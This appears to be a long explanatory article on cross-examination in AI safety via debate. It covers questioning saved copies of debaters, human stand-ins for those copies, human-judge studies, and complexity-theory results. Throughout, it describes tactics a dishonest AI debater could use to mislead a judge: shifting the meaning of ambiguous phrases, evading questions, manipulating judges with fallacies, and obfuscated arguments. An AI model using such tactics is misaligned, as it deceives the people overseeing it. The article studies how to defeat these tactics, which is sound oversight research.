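The ten attempts matter because language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a copy would say "ice and air" 70% of the time and "only the ice" 30% of the time. Asking once reveals only one of these answers, while asking ten times reveals both with a probability of about 97%. Even an answer that comes up only one time in ten will appear at least once in about 65% of sets of ten questions. The opponent can therefore learn the debater's usual meaning and also obtain an answer that it gives only occasionally. This also puts an honest debater who sometimes misspeaks at a disadvantage.

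The saved copy also gives the team a way to define what a vague phrase means. One of the researchers told a reader that a debater's question means whatever a copy of that debater, saved as it wrote the question, would say it means. The researcher was fairly comfortable with this definition for text written during a debate, but less so for the opening question, which comes from a person. It isn't clear whether that question's meaning should include things the person didn't know when asking.

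### Consistent or inconsistent

When an argument rests on a phrase with two meanings, the honest debater can ask several saved copies of its opponent which meaning the opponent intended before deciding which step to attack.

If the copies consistently give the reading that makes the premise true, the honest debater attacks the step from the premise to the conclusion. If they consistently give the reading that supports the conclusion, the honest debater attacks the premise itself. Either way, the dishonest debater is in the same position as if it had stated the definition in its opening argument.

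If the copies disagree, the dishonest debater can't safely defend either reading. Whichever one it relies on in a later round, the honest debater can probably show the judge a contradictory answer from an earlier copy. The judge can then compare two short statements from the same debater. Without the saved copies, the honest debater would have to explain the shift in its own words and hope that the judge looked back at an earlier round.

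Cross-examination also stops Alice from moving the extra prime into whichever half Bob ignores. Bob asks one copy of Alice how many primes there are from 1 to 50 and another how many there are from 51 to 100. If the copies give the true counts, 15 and 10, the total is 25, which contradicts her claim of 26. If their counts add up to 26, at least one is wrong, and Bob examines a half with a wrong count. Alice can make the copies agree by deciding in advance where to put the extra prime, but then it stays there and Bob can find it.

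### Questioning the iceberg debater

The iceberg debater claimed that once the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower in the water and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. Barnes and colleagues work through what happens when the honest debater asks, in about 130 characters, whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice.

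**The copies usually answer "only the ice".** The honest debater accepts that the displacement increases (from 850 to 900 litres in the earlier example) but attacks the next step, because water spills only if the ice and air together take up more room, and they don't. If the dishonest debater then says it meant the ice and the air, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's answer.

**The copies usually answer "the ice and the air".** The honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The ice sinks lower, but the air escapes, and the total stays at 900 litres. If the dishonest debater replies that more ice is underwater, that is true but no longer relevant, because the copies said that the air counts too.

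**The copies refuse to answer or reject both options.** The honest debater rephrases the question to address the objection. Suppose a copy says it meant the amount of water displaced by the berg's weight, rather than either volume. That is a reasonable meaning, so the honest debater asks whether this amount changes when the air escapes. Ignoring the weight of the air, the berg weighs 900 kilograms before and after, so it displaces 900 litres both times. A copy that says the amount stays the same has given up the argument for an overflow, while one that says it increases has made a false claim that the honest debater can attack. If the copies reject every version of the question, the honest debater shows the judge one of their replies as evidence of evasion.

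Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to win reliably in the first two cases, but only hope the method will work in the third. They didn't measure how often these predictions came true. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but their debaters were people and had to use substitutes for saved copies.

### Giving "between" exact endpoints

The team also wrote out a complete debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. The first round narrows the dispute to the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims there are five primes and the honest debater says four.

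To defend the five, the dishonest debater counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". Before making any objection, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using only the signs for less than, greater than and equal to. This leaves four possible answers:

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | What the honest debater attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 and less than 10 | 7 | The count of two |
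| More than 5 and at most 10 | 7 | The count of two |
| At least 5 and less than 10 | 5 and 7 | Adding the counts, because both include 5 |
| At least 5 and at most 10 | 5 and 7 | Adding the counts, because both include 5 |

Including the upper endpoint makes no difference, since 10 isn't prime. Which step is false depends on whether the definition includes the lower endpoint, but one of the steps is false under every definition.

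In the team's example, the copy chooses "more than 5 and at most 10". The two ranges now fit together without overlapping, but the second contains only one prime. The honest debater objects to the count of two, and the final round is about that count. The judge sees the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10, the objection that there is only one, and the question and answer that define the range. To decide the debate, the judge has to check the numbers from 6 to 10 and find that only 7 is prime.

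Because the honest debater asked before objecting, it could choose the right step to challenge the first time. If it had attacked the count of two without asking, the dishonest debater could have said that the range included 5. The honest debater would then have had to question earlier copies to find out whether "between" had that meaning when the argument began. If those copies consistently said yes, the dishonest debater would be correct about the count, and the flaw would be in the addition, which was no longer the subject of the round.

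### Refusing to answer

A dishonest debater may do better to give no definition, because giving one exposes a false step and giving several makes it contradict itself. Dishonest debaters in the free-text debates often succeeded with this tactic, and a saved copy can be as evasive as the original.

As a remedy, Barnes and colleagues suggest stopping a debater from using a claim that it refused to affirm. Suppose the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent whether it agrees with some claim, and the copy replies that the claim is badly framed and is neither true nor false. If the opponent later relies on that claim, the honest debater can show the judge the copy's reply. A debater needs specific claims to make a case, so it can't refuse to affirm all of them.

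This is fairer than penalising every vague answer. An honest debater will sometimes get a question that is badly framed or offers two wrong options, and should be able to say so. It loses little by doing this unless its own argument later depends on the claim it rejected.

The judge still has to recognise the claim when it returns in different words. A debater might decline to say whether the iceberg's displacement increases, then argue in the next round that "more of the berg is now under the surface". The honest debater can ask a copy whether the two claims mean the same thing, but the copy may evade that question too.

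Barnes and colleagues describe their own argument on this point as "hand-wavy". They thought some dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency. They also worried that cross-examination could give a dishonest debater new ways to force a draw through confusion or delay.

### Erasing a language model's memory

Saving a copy of a debater takes almost no work when the debater is a language model. The model's output depends on its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and on its context, the text it receives as input. During a debate, the context contains the messages so far. To restore a debater to the end of the second round, a program gives the same model only the messages up to that point, followed by the cross-examination question. To get ten answers, it does this ten times.

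In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define cross-examination as questioning independent copies of the debaters that can't communicate. They note that researchers can run several copies of a model or, more efficiently, question the same one after removing the debate's earlier messages from its context. In their version the judge can question the copies too, whereas under OpenAI's rules only the debaters can.

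The saved copy can come from any point in the debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives an example in which a debater called Bob questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier while the judge watches. It also proposes giving debaters tools for examining each other's internal workings, including those of earlier copies. If these tools worked well enough, they might help when a copy gave evasive or false answers.

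In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a debater can cross-examine its opponent at any point by erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the rules penalise the opponent for contradicting it. This stops debaters from gaining by calling the same proposition true on one branch and false on another.

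What the opponent can usefully ask depends on how much of the debate the copy retains. In OpenAI's version, the copy still has everything up to its statement, so it can explain what it meant by "the iceberg" in that sentence. A copy with no memory of the debate can't explain what it meant, so the opponent has to ask about a proposition that makes sense on its own, such as "there are 16 primes from 1 to 50". "The iceberg's displacement increases" would be as ambiguous to the copy as it is to the judge, so the opponent would have to spell out a precise meaning in the question and ask whether that version was true.

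Removing messages also doesn't help if the question gives away what they contained. An opponent who begins with "You now say that the air counts" tells the copy which meaning the debater later found convenient. Barnes and colleagues rely on the copy's answer being independent of everything between the statement and the question, so the opponent has to word the question neutrally. Even then, a debater trained on many such questions might learn to guess from the wording which step the opponent is attacking.

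The honest debater also has to know what to ask. Barnes and colleagues assume that the two debaters are copies of the same model and that each knows what the other knows, including how the other would answer a question. One reader objected that copies wouldn't necessarily share knowledge, since two identical players with separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters could share internal activations, the intermediate results of the model's calculations, as well as weights. In practice this might mean consulting one model twice. The respondent was uncertain about this detail but considered it a smaller problem than whether anything like debate would work at all.

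If the debaters do know each other this well, training may become unstable. A dishonest debater wants all its copies to give the same answer, but doesn't want its opponent to predict that answer. The copies can't confer, so they can agree only by working out the answer from what they all know, which the opponent also knows. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and can't secretly agree on a move. If they can reliably settle on rock, their opponents can predict it and settle on paper, which the first team can predict in turn. The researchers think this kind of game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies in which neither side would want to change its own, and expected that it might produce strange behaviour in training.

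### The judge's instructions

Cross-examination can expose a contradiction, but the judge needs to know how much weight to give it. In an ordinary argument, a person can contradict themselves on one point and still be right overall. OpenAI tells the judge in its rules that both debaters are trying their best to win, but that exactly one is also trying to be as helpful as possible and make true claims. Elsewhere, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely truthful and doesn't try to mislead.

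If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or been misleading, that debater should lose, however good the rest of its case looks. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true, because a perfectly honest debater wouldn't agree to something it knew was false. The judge then has to look for evidence of a lie, which Barnes and colleagues think can be much easier than weighing two complete arguments on a subject the judge doesn't understand.

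Because of the second consequence, the debaters can also use cross-examination before the main argument begins, questioning each other about basic points to establish a set of claims they both accept. In the iceberg debate, they might agree that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the judge wouldn't have to learn why. The risk is that two copies of the same model, even if honest, are likely to share its mistakes, and the judge will accept any false claim that both believe.

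Although the instructions say to assume that one debater is honest, both might lie in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change which strategy is best. Suppose two copies of a model use the same dishonest strategy, so each wins half the time. If an honest debater would beat that strategy in 55% of debates, either copy could win more often by becoming honest. As long as an honest debater wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, no dishonest strategy can be the best. The judge may decide badly between two liars, but those decisions don't affect this conclusion.

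The argument depends on honesty having that advantage, which the rules are meant to provide. It also describes only the end point of training, not how a model would get there. A model that starts out misleading the judge ten times in a debate may have to get down to five before it reaches none. If the judge reliably favours only complete honesty, halving the number of misleading claims might not win the model any more debates, and training wouldn't push it towards honesty. Barnes and colleagues saw this as a possible obstacle and hadn't resolved it.

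A reader was more optimistic, arguing that when both debaters lie and many debates end with one of them caught, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first. A debater would then gain by lying less, even if it didn't stop completely. But the reader thought this would depend on how judges treat lies about minor points, since a debater caught in one will argue that it doesn't matter.

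## Substitutes for saved copies when the debaters are human

Because nobody can save a copy of a person, Barnes and colleagues wrote two sets of rules meant to give OpenAI's human debaters the incentives that saved copies would. One calls for replaying part of the debate, and the other for bringing in a teammate who hasn't seen the later rounds.

### Going back and playing again

Good-faith backtracking starts when a debater gets an unexpected answer in cross-examination. The debate returns to the round the question was about, and the debater who answered confirms the answer and must keep to it from then on. The debate then resumes from that round, and the questioner, who now knows the answer, can make different moves.

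Suppose the honest debater assumes that "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air, so they attack the claim that the displacement increases. Two rounds later, the dishonest debater says the phrase meant only the ice. The debate goes back to the opening argument with that meaning fixed. This time, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the inference that this causes the overflow.

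The dishonest debater still knew which step was under attack when choosing the meaning. Backtracking makes that knowledge useless because the honest debater gets to choose again afterwards, whereas restoring a saved copy would remove the knowledge itself. Barnes and colleagues reason that if a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side must have been able to predict the other's answers to every question it wanted to use. The effect is the same as if both had committed to those answers.

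The rules require good faith because a debater who expects to lose could prolong the debate forever by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. Even sincere debaters might need a very long time, since each replay can follow a new branch with new phrases to misunderstand. Ten rounds with two possible branches each give 1,024 routes through the debate.

To keep surprises rare, Barnes and Christiano later asked debaters to tell each other in advance, as fully as possible, how they would answer such questions. A surprised debater could go back to where the disputed term first appeared and change both their own answers and their choice of branch.

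This asks the dishonest debater to mislead the judge while being candid with the opponent. In August 2020, Barnes similarly sought dishonest debaters who would be adversarial in the debates but cooperative in working out the rules of the experiment (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*).

Barnes and colleagues believed that saved copies would give models the right incentives, which left only the human version to solve, so they thought it was fine to assume good faith from human debaters. Under that assumption, a win for the honest side is evidence that honesty wins once a liar's meanings are fixed, but not that questioning saved copies would fix them, because the human debaters had agreed to keep their meanings fixed.

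### Bringing in a teammate

The second set of rules relies less on good faith. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, has Amy as a teammate, and Bob, the honest debater, has Ben.

1. Amy and Ben leave the room, and Alice and Bob start debating. Both can write as many notes as they like about what they mean. The two debaters can read all the notes, but the judge can't.
2. Bob asks about something Alice said earlier, and she answers. If he suspects that she fitted her answer to the later rounds, he challenges it.
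3. Amy reads the debate and the notes only up to the point that the question is about, then answers the same question.
4. Ben reads the whole debate so far, sees both answers, and guesses which one is Amy's.
5. If he guesses correctly, his team wins the debate.

Amy takes the place of the saved copy. If Alice has been adjusting her meaning to suit the argument, her answer should differ from Amy's in a way that Ben can predict. Suppose a phrase has two meanings and Alice always gives the convenient one, while Amy, who has no notes to guide her, is equally likely to give either. Ben recognises the convenient answer as Alice's when the two differ and has to guess when they match, so he is right 75% of the time.

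Alice can improve her chances by writing down what she means before Bob attacks, so that Amy gives the same answer. But Bob can also read the note and learn which step to attack.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested these rules and expected them to have problems. Readers soon pointed some out in the comments.

### Challenges without a good reason

One reader asked what would happen if the two answers were the same or differed only in style. Ben would have to guess, and he would be right half the time. An honest team that answered every question consistently would therefore lose half the challenges against it.

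Making a team lose the debate if it guesses wrong doesn't solve this. As the reader pointed out, a dishonest team should challenge an answer as soon as its chance of convincing the judge drops below 50%. A team with a 20% chance of winning could raise that chance to 50% by challenging an answer it had no doubts about.

The rules could cancel any challenge in which the answers match, but a challenge also leaks information, because Ben has to read the whole debate to make his guess. If Alice later challenges one of Bob's answers, Ben, as Bob's teammate, should answer without knowing what came after Bob's statement, but he already knows. The reader noticed that a debater in trouble over two conflicting answers could call a challenge just so that their partner could read the context and reach the same conclusion. Allowing only one challenge per debate would give the dishonest team a reason to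 use it early, before the honest team needed it.

In another comment, a reader worried that Amy could predict how the debate would go and match her answer to Alice's. This reader preferred to have Alice answer directly, with Bob asking her as soon as he suspected that she was hiding behind an ambiguity. Bob might then have to abandon his line of attack and start again on the other step. The reader thought this would take longer but be more secure.

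### Yes-or-no questions

A challenge called for no good reason should almost never succeed. To achieve this, a reader suggested that Bob choose an earlier round and ask a yes-or-no question about it. Alice answers, Amy answers from Alice's notes up to that round, and Bob wins outright if their answers differ. Ben doesn't take part, so he is still available if Alice later challenges Bob.

The reader who proposed this also saw that a dishonest debater could abuse it by asking a question so abstruse and irrelevant to the debate that two honest teammates might well disagree. The reader had in mind more sophisticated versions of the puzzle about a tree falling in a forest. In the physics debates, the question might be whether an iceberg that has lost its air is still the same iceberg. Repeated challenges are also dangerous on ordinary questions, because teammates who agree 95% of the time have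 about a 40% chance of disagreeing at least once in ten questions.

Yes-or-no questions also catch fewer tricks. Under the original rules, Ben could judge whether a difference between answers mattered, and he would normally treat "dog" from Alice and "canine" from Amy as the same answer. A reader compared premise shifting to a guessing game in which a player changes the secret word whenever the guesses get close. If the player's teammate has to name the word, the player has to put one in the notes and keep to it. But if the teammate only has to say whether the notes contain a word, the teammate can say yes even when there is no word, because the notes can include an instruction to pretend.

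Worse, a team could agree to answer yes to everything and never contradict itself. The suggested remedy was to reverse the question at random for one of the two teammates. Alice might be asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and Amy whether it excludes the air, so that two yeses contradict each other. This fails if the teammates can tell which version they have. If the reversed question always contains the word "not", for example, they can agree to answer no whenever they see it. Bob can also ask only questions that are easy to reverse, which limits what he can investigate.

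Someone replied that Bob could instead exploit the habit. If he knows Alice's team always says yes, he can ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then use the answer to attack her claim that the displacement increases.

Under some simple assumptions, Bob's chance of winning a single challenge would be:

| Alice and Amy | Ben guesses | Yes-or-no answers must agree | One question is reversed |
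|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a clear question | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest, with a question so obscure that each answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Dishonest, with Alice giving the convenient answer and Amy answering at random | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Dishonest, with both always saying yes | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Yes-or-no questions protect an honest team that has made a clear statement. But when the question is obscure enough, an honest team loses as often as a team whose debater has changed the meaning.

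### A teammate who answers from notes

The team version that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 is simpler. When Bob asks about one of Alice's statements, Amy, who has seen the debate only up to that statement, comes in and has to answer. Ben doesn't have to guess anything, and nobody wins automatically under the rule. If Amy's answer contradicts what Alice says later, Bob can quote it to the judge. This gives Alice a reason to write clear notes about how she wants Amy to respond.

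Several of the earlier objections matter much less under this rule. A losing team can't gamble on a challenge, because asking a question wins nothing by itself. The questioner's teammate also doesn't have to read the later rounds. If Bob asks something abstruse, he may get a strange answer, but he still has to persuade the judge that the answer matters.

Unlike a saved copy of Alice, Amy has only Alice's notes and whatever she can work out herself. If Alice were honest and Amy misread the notes, the judge could see a contradiction where Alice had been consistent. The surrounding argument should prevent some of these mistakes. One reader considered an honest debater who uses x to mean 2 in one place and, after squaring it, 4 in another, and thought the context would probably make each use clear.

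A teammate is also harder to reuse than a model. Once Amy has read the third round to answer one question, she can't answer another about the first round as if she had read no further. Getting ten independent answers, as the rules for saved copies allow, would take ten teammates.

### The evidence from human debates

Barnes and colleagues wrote in their first report that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice". A year later, Barnes and Christiano said they had tested debate with human judges and debaters, and they listed cross-examination as their solution to ambiguity. Neither report gives judges' accuracy with and without cross-examination, or the number of debates that used each substitute.

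In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work, which was closer to fiddling with the rules while people pretended to be the models. Barnes did think that changing the rules had fixed the ambiguity problem, and that view carries some weight because Barnes took part in the debates and saw the tricks succeed under earlier rules. But the team also changed how debaters chose a branch, how they could challenge a misleading set of claims, and how it selected judges. Without a comparison that changed only cross-examination, it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from cross-examination.

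The 2020 recruitment drive could have produced stronger evidence. Barnes wanted honest debaters who could practise at least five hours a week for two months or more, at $30 an hour, and opponents who believed that some dishonest strategy should beat them. If the first few opponents exposed no flaw in the debate rules, the plan was to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. In their report that December, Barnes and Christiano didn't say how often the dishonest side won.

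Later studies with human judges made other comparisons, so they don't show whether a debater benefits from questioning an earlier version of its opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with hearing from a single adviser, which bears on whether a judge benefits from hearing a second side. When the debaters and advisers were people, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after hearing from one adviser. When they were AIs, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% of the time after hearing from one adviser.

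Carro and colleagues didn't let their AI debaters cross-examine each other. In their single-adviser sessions, a judge questioned the adviser between its statements, and these sessions didn't help human judges. This is weak evidence about cross-examination, because the adviser could see everything it had already said and no opponent with expert knowledge chose the questions.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, address dishonest tactics more directly. They had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, and each debate had six fixed turns. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to influence the judge. Together, these tactics moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points. The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, because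 the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

Liu and colleagues used seven kinds of fallacy, including straw men and false dilemmas, but not the use of one phrase in two senses. They also left the other side's speeches as they were in the original debate, so the opponent could not respond to the manipulation or ask questions about it.

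## What cross-examination achieves in theory and where the proof stops

The human debates left it unclear how much cross-examination helps. More definite claims come from complexity theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve with limited time or memory. Barnes and colleagues argue that questioning saved copies extends the problems debate can solve from a class called PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP.

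In the theory, the judge is a computer program. Its running time must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential quantities such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Like a human judge, the program can read a debate of reasonable length but can't try every possibility. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

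### What PSPACE and NEXP contain

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A computer can follow one line of play to the end, then back up and reuse the same memory for the next, although trying them all could take exponentially long.

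The original 2018 debate proposal included a proof that, with perfect play, debate gives a polynomial-time judge the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Under those rules, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because it is a game with a limited number of moves. Barnes and colleagues point out that a computer can solve such a game, as it would Hex, by searching through the possible transcripts with only enough memory for one at a time.

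NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. For example, suppose a short rule determines which of the 2¹⁰⁰ countries on a map share a border, and the problem is to decide whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A valid colouring would prove that it can, but would be too long for anyone to write down. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

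With saved copies, Alice can defend a colouring without writing it down. Bob asks one copy for the colour of a country and another for the colour of its neighbour, and the judge compares the two answers. If Alice is honest, her copies can all use the same valid colouring, such as the first in alphabetical order. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed set of answers must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob points to that pair. Without copies, Alice would know which border Bob was testing and could choose the second colour to fit the first.

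The copies also remove the reason debate was limited to PSPACE. A search through transcripts lets Alice choose a new answer on every branch, but her copies must answer without knowing which branch they are on.

### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues make the argument with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that works one step at a time. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state (everything in its memory at one moment) is too large for the judge to read. Alice falsely claims that the machine finishes in state C. To support this, she describes the machine's state at the start, halfway through and at the end.

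If the states were short, Bob could use the same method as with the prime numbers, repeatedly choosing a half that contains a mistake until one step remained. But Alice can give the judge only a brief description of each state, and an enormous number of exact states fit each description.

This does little harm in the first round, when the start and end are fixed. Exactly one middle state follows from the start, and a different one would lead to C, so the two differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for one of the differing bits and uses her answer to choose which half to attack.

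After another round or two, Alice is describing a stretch of the computation that starts at X, passes through Y and ends at Z, and all three descriptions are vague. Many exact versions of Y may follow from some version of X, and many may lead to some version of Z, even if no version of Y does both. Bob can't find out which half is wrong with any manageable number of questions. Alice can give Y one meaning if he attacks the first half and another if he attacks the second, as the iceberg debater did with "displacement".

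Now suppose that Bob can question copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate, and can ask them for any bit of any state. If 60% of the copies would say that the seventh bit of the thousandth state is 1, their majority answer is 1. The majority answers for every bit form a complete record of the computation. Alice's behaviour fixed this record before the debate began, even if she never worked it out in full.

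If this record starts correctly and ends in C, it must contain a wrong step. Bob can play as if Alice had published it, choosing the half with the wrong step each time. Eventually they disagree about a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. Alice can then do one of two things:

- **She gives the bits in the record.** The judge can see that the step is wrong.
- **She changes a bit to make the step correct.** Bob asks copies from the start of the debate for that bit. Each gives the recorded value more than half the time, so ten questions will produce a contradiction with a probability of at least 99.9%.

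An exact tie among the copies wouldn't save Alice either, because Bob could get both values by asking a few times.

### Provers who can't talk to each other

The idea of separating witnesses to catch a lie predates AI debate. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs in 1988. In these proofs, several all-powerful provers try to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a statement is true, and none of them can hear the verifier's exchanges with the others. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that two such provers can establish exactly the statements in NEXP. A single prover can establish only those in PSPACE, so separating the provers extends the reach of the proof from PSPACE to NEXP, as adding saved copies does for debate.

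Babai and colleagues trace the difference to when a prover has to fix its answers. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions that came before. The verifier can prevent this by asking one prover all its questions, then asking the other prover one of them at random. If there are 100 questions and the first prover adapts one answer, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of noticing. If it repeats the test 1,000 times, the provers have only about one chance in 23,000 of going undetected throughout.

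The two provers are on the same side, so the verifier has to find their lies without help. On the enormous map, random checks would almost never find a single pair of neighbours with the same colour. Babai and colleagues turn the claim into algebra so that one false statement forces the provers to make others that random checks are likely to catch. In a debate, Bob can simply show the judge where the two colours match.

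This difference matters when the proof depends on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation consults a black box, such as a person's opinion. Their method avoids this problem by making the provers compete.

An earlier result by Peterson and Reif, which Babai and colleagues describe, is even closer to cross-examination. It characterises NEXP as a game in which two teammates who can't communicate face an opponent who talks to both. If the teammates are copies of Alice and the opponent is Bob, this is much the same game that OpenAI's researchers proposed, which is good reason to believe their claim about NEXP.

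### Writing down every step

These results allow the honest debater to do exponential work, which no real model could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for rules under which an honest debater needs little more work than solving the problem alone would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the judge's work also stays small.

Besides the questioning of independent copies, their definition of cross-examination lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. The basic protocol relies on this selective reading:

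1. Alice carries out an agreed computation and writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step. If it is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

If Alice is honest, every step passes, so it doesn't matter which one Bob names. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself and comparing the results.

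Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the resources the protocol needs with those needed by a recursive debate in which Alice states the computer's whole memory at the midpoint of each stretch of the computation. In the table, T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the amount of memory it uses, and l is the length of a question that needs human judgement. The formulas leave out constant factors.

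| Cost | Recursive debate | Alice writes every step |
|---|---|---|
| Each debater's work | T log T | T log T |
| Judge's work | S log T | l log T |
| Questions for a human | Constant | Constant |

For a million steps, the logarithm is about 20, which is the number of bits Bob needs to name one step. If the computation uses 100,000 characters of memory and a question for a human is 500 characters long, the judge's work falls from two million units (100,000 × 20) to 10,000 (500 × 20), ignoring constant factors.

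The number of human judgements required doesn't grow with the length of the work. If a model drafts a long contract, a person needs to look at only a few sentences, even though a misplaced comma anywhere in it could be expensive.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which each judgement has a probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. She estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

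In this version, the protocol uses copies of the debaters to stop either one from controlling the random draws. Alice must draw each judgement at random according to the probability she stated. For each draw, she gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as one of the copies is honest.

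The number of human judgements still doesn't depend directly on the length of the work, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how much small changes in people's judgements can alter the final answer. The constant is also very large, so even with K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this a lot, but the theorem itself doesn't guarantee a practical number.

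*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob names a gate he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, this is 23 bits. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least about log n bits, and random checks barely reduce this.

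### Saved copies and written steps

In the 2026 paper, "cross-examination" means that Alice writes everything down and her opponent, Bob, can point to an error, without any saved copies. In effect, Alice commits to all her premises in advance, which is manageable for the judge because Bob directs them to only one premise.

Cross-examination with saved copies can settle harder problems than the 2026 version, because the copies can answer questions about a proof too long for anyone to write. In the 2026 version, the judge reads so little that Bob can direct them to only a polynomial number of places, so debate stays essentially within PSPACE.

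They also differ when the argument is in ordinary language. The theorems about written steps assume that the judge can tell whether a step is correct by reading it and the entries it depends on. "The iceberg's displacement increases" doesn't meet that condition, because it is true under one definition and false under another. Writing the sentence down early doesn't settle which definition Alice meant, so Bob may still need to ask a copy of her.

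In the basic protocol, a debater who reaches the right answer can also lose because of a mistake in one step. A debater who gets one step in 10,000 wrong, on average, has only about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake.

### Predicting what the copies would say

When Alice writes down every step, Bob can read what he has to attack. In the argument for NEXP, he has to know what her copies would say about an exponentially long computation, and he can't ask them about all of it. The argument therefore works only if Bob can predict how often her copies would give each answer.

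*How to Avoid Debate* criticises debate for assuming that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic. It proposes returning to a single prover, with new protocols that allow for human judgement.

Even if Bob can predict Alice perfectly, training may not converge. The argument establishes that each dishonest strategy loses to some attack, but different strategies may need different attacks. If Bob learns to attack the first half of the computation, Alice does better by putting her mistake in the second half, and Bob then has to change his attack.

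Players in ordinary rock-paper-scissors avoid this chase by choosing at random. That doesn't work in the team version, because teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time and usually lose to a team that always plays rock. Random answers would expose Alice's copies in the same way.

The NEXP result implies that a liar can always be beaten. But if Barnes and colleagues are right that the game has no equilibrium, there is no stable pair of strategies for training to reach.

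### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob also needs to be able to find the mistake. Debaters with unlimited computing power can always do this, but real debaters sometimes can't. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Multiplying them was easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A computer can still quickly show that the number isn't prime, because some tests detect this without finding any factors.

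The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Bob correctly says it does, runs a primality test, and proves that the test is reliable. Alice says it doesn't. She only has to rule out prime factors up to the number's square root, because two factors larger than that would multiply to more than the number itself. She picks a number X in this range and makes two claims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none between X and the square root.

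Bob knows that one claim is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number, so he can only guess. Alice then splits the range he chose in two, and he has to guess again. After 20 guesses, the chance that his range still contains the factor is about one in a million. Narrowing the range to a single number would take roughly 1,000 rounds.

Cross-examination doesn't help Alice's opponent. Each of her copies says that the range he asks about contains no factor, and they all mean the same thing by this. She can be consistent and still win, because nobody can show the judge which of her claims is false.

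Like Bob, Alice can say that one of the steps in her opponent's proof must be wrong but that she doesn't know which. If the judge checks a few steps of each proof, they will probably all be correct. To tell the arguments apart reliably, the judge would have to check so many steps that the debate would no longer save any work.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so nobody having found one is evidence that the proof is correct. A reader also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of Bob's proof. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments in which the honest and dishonest sides look alike.

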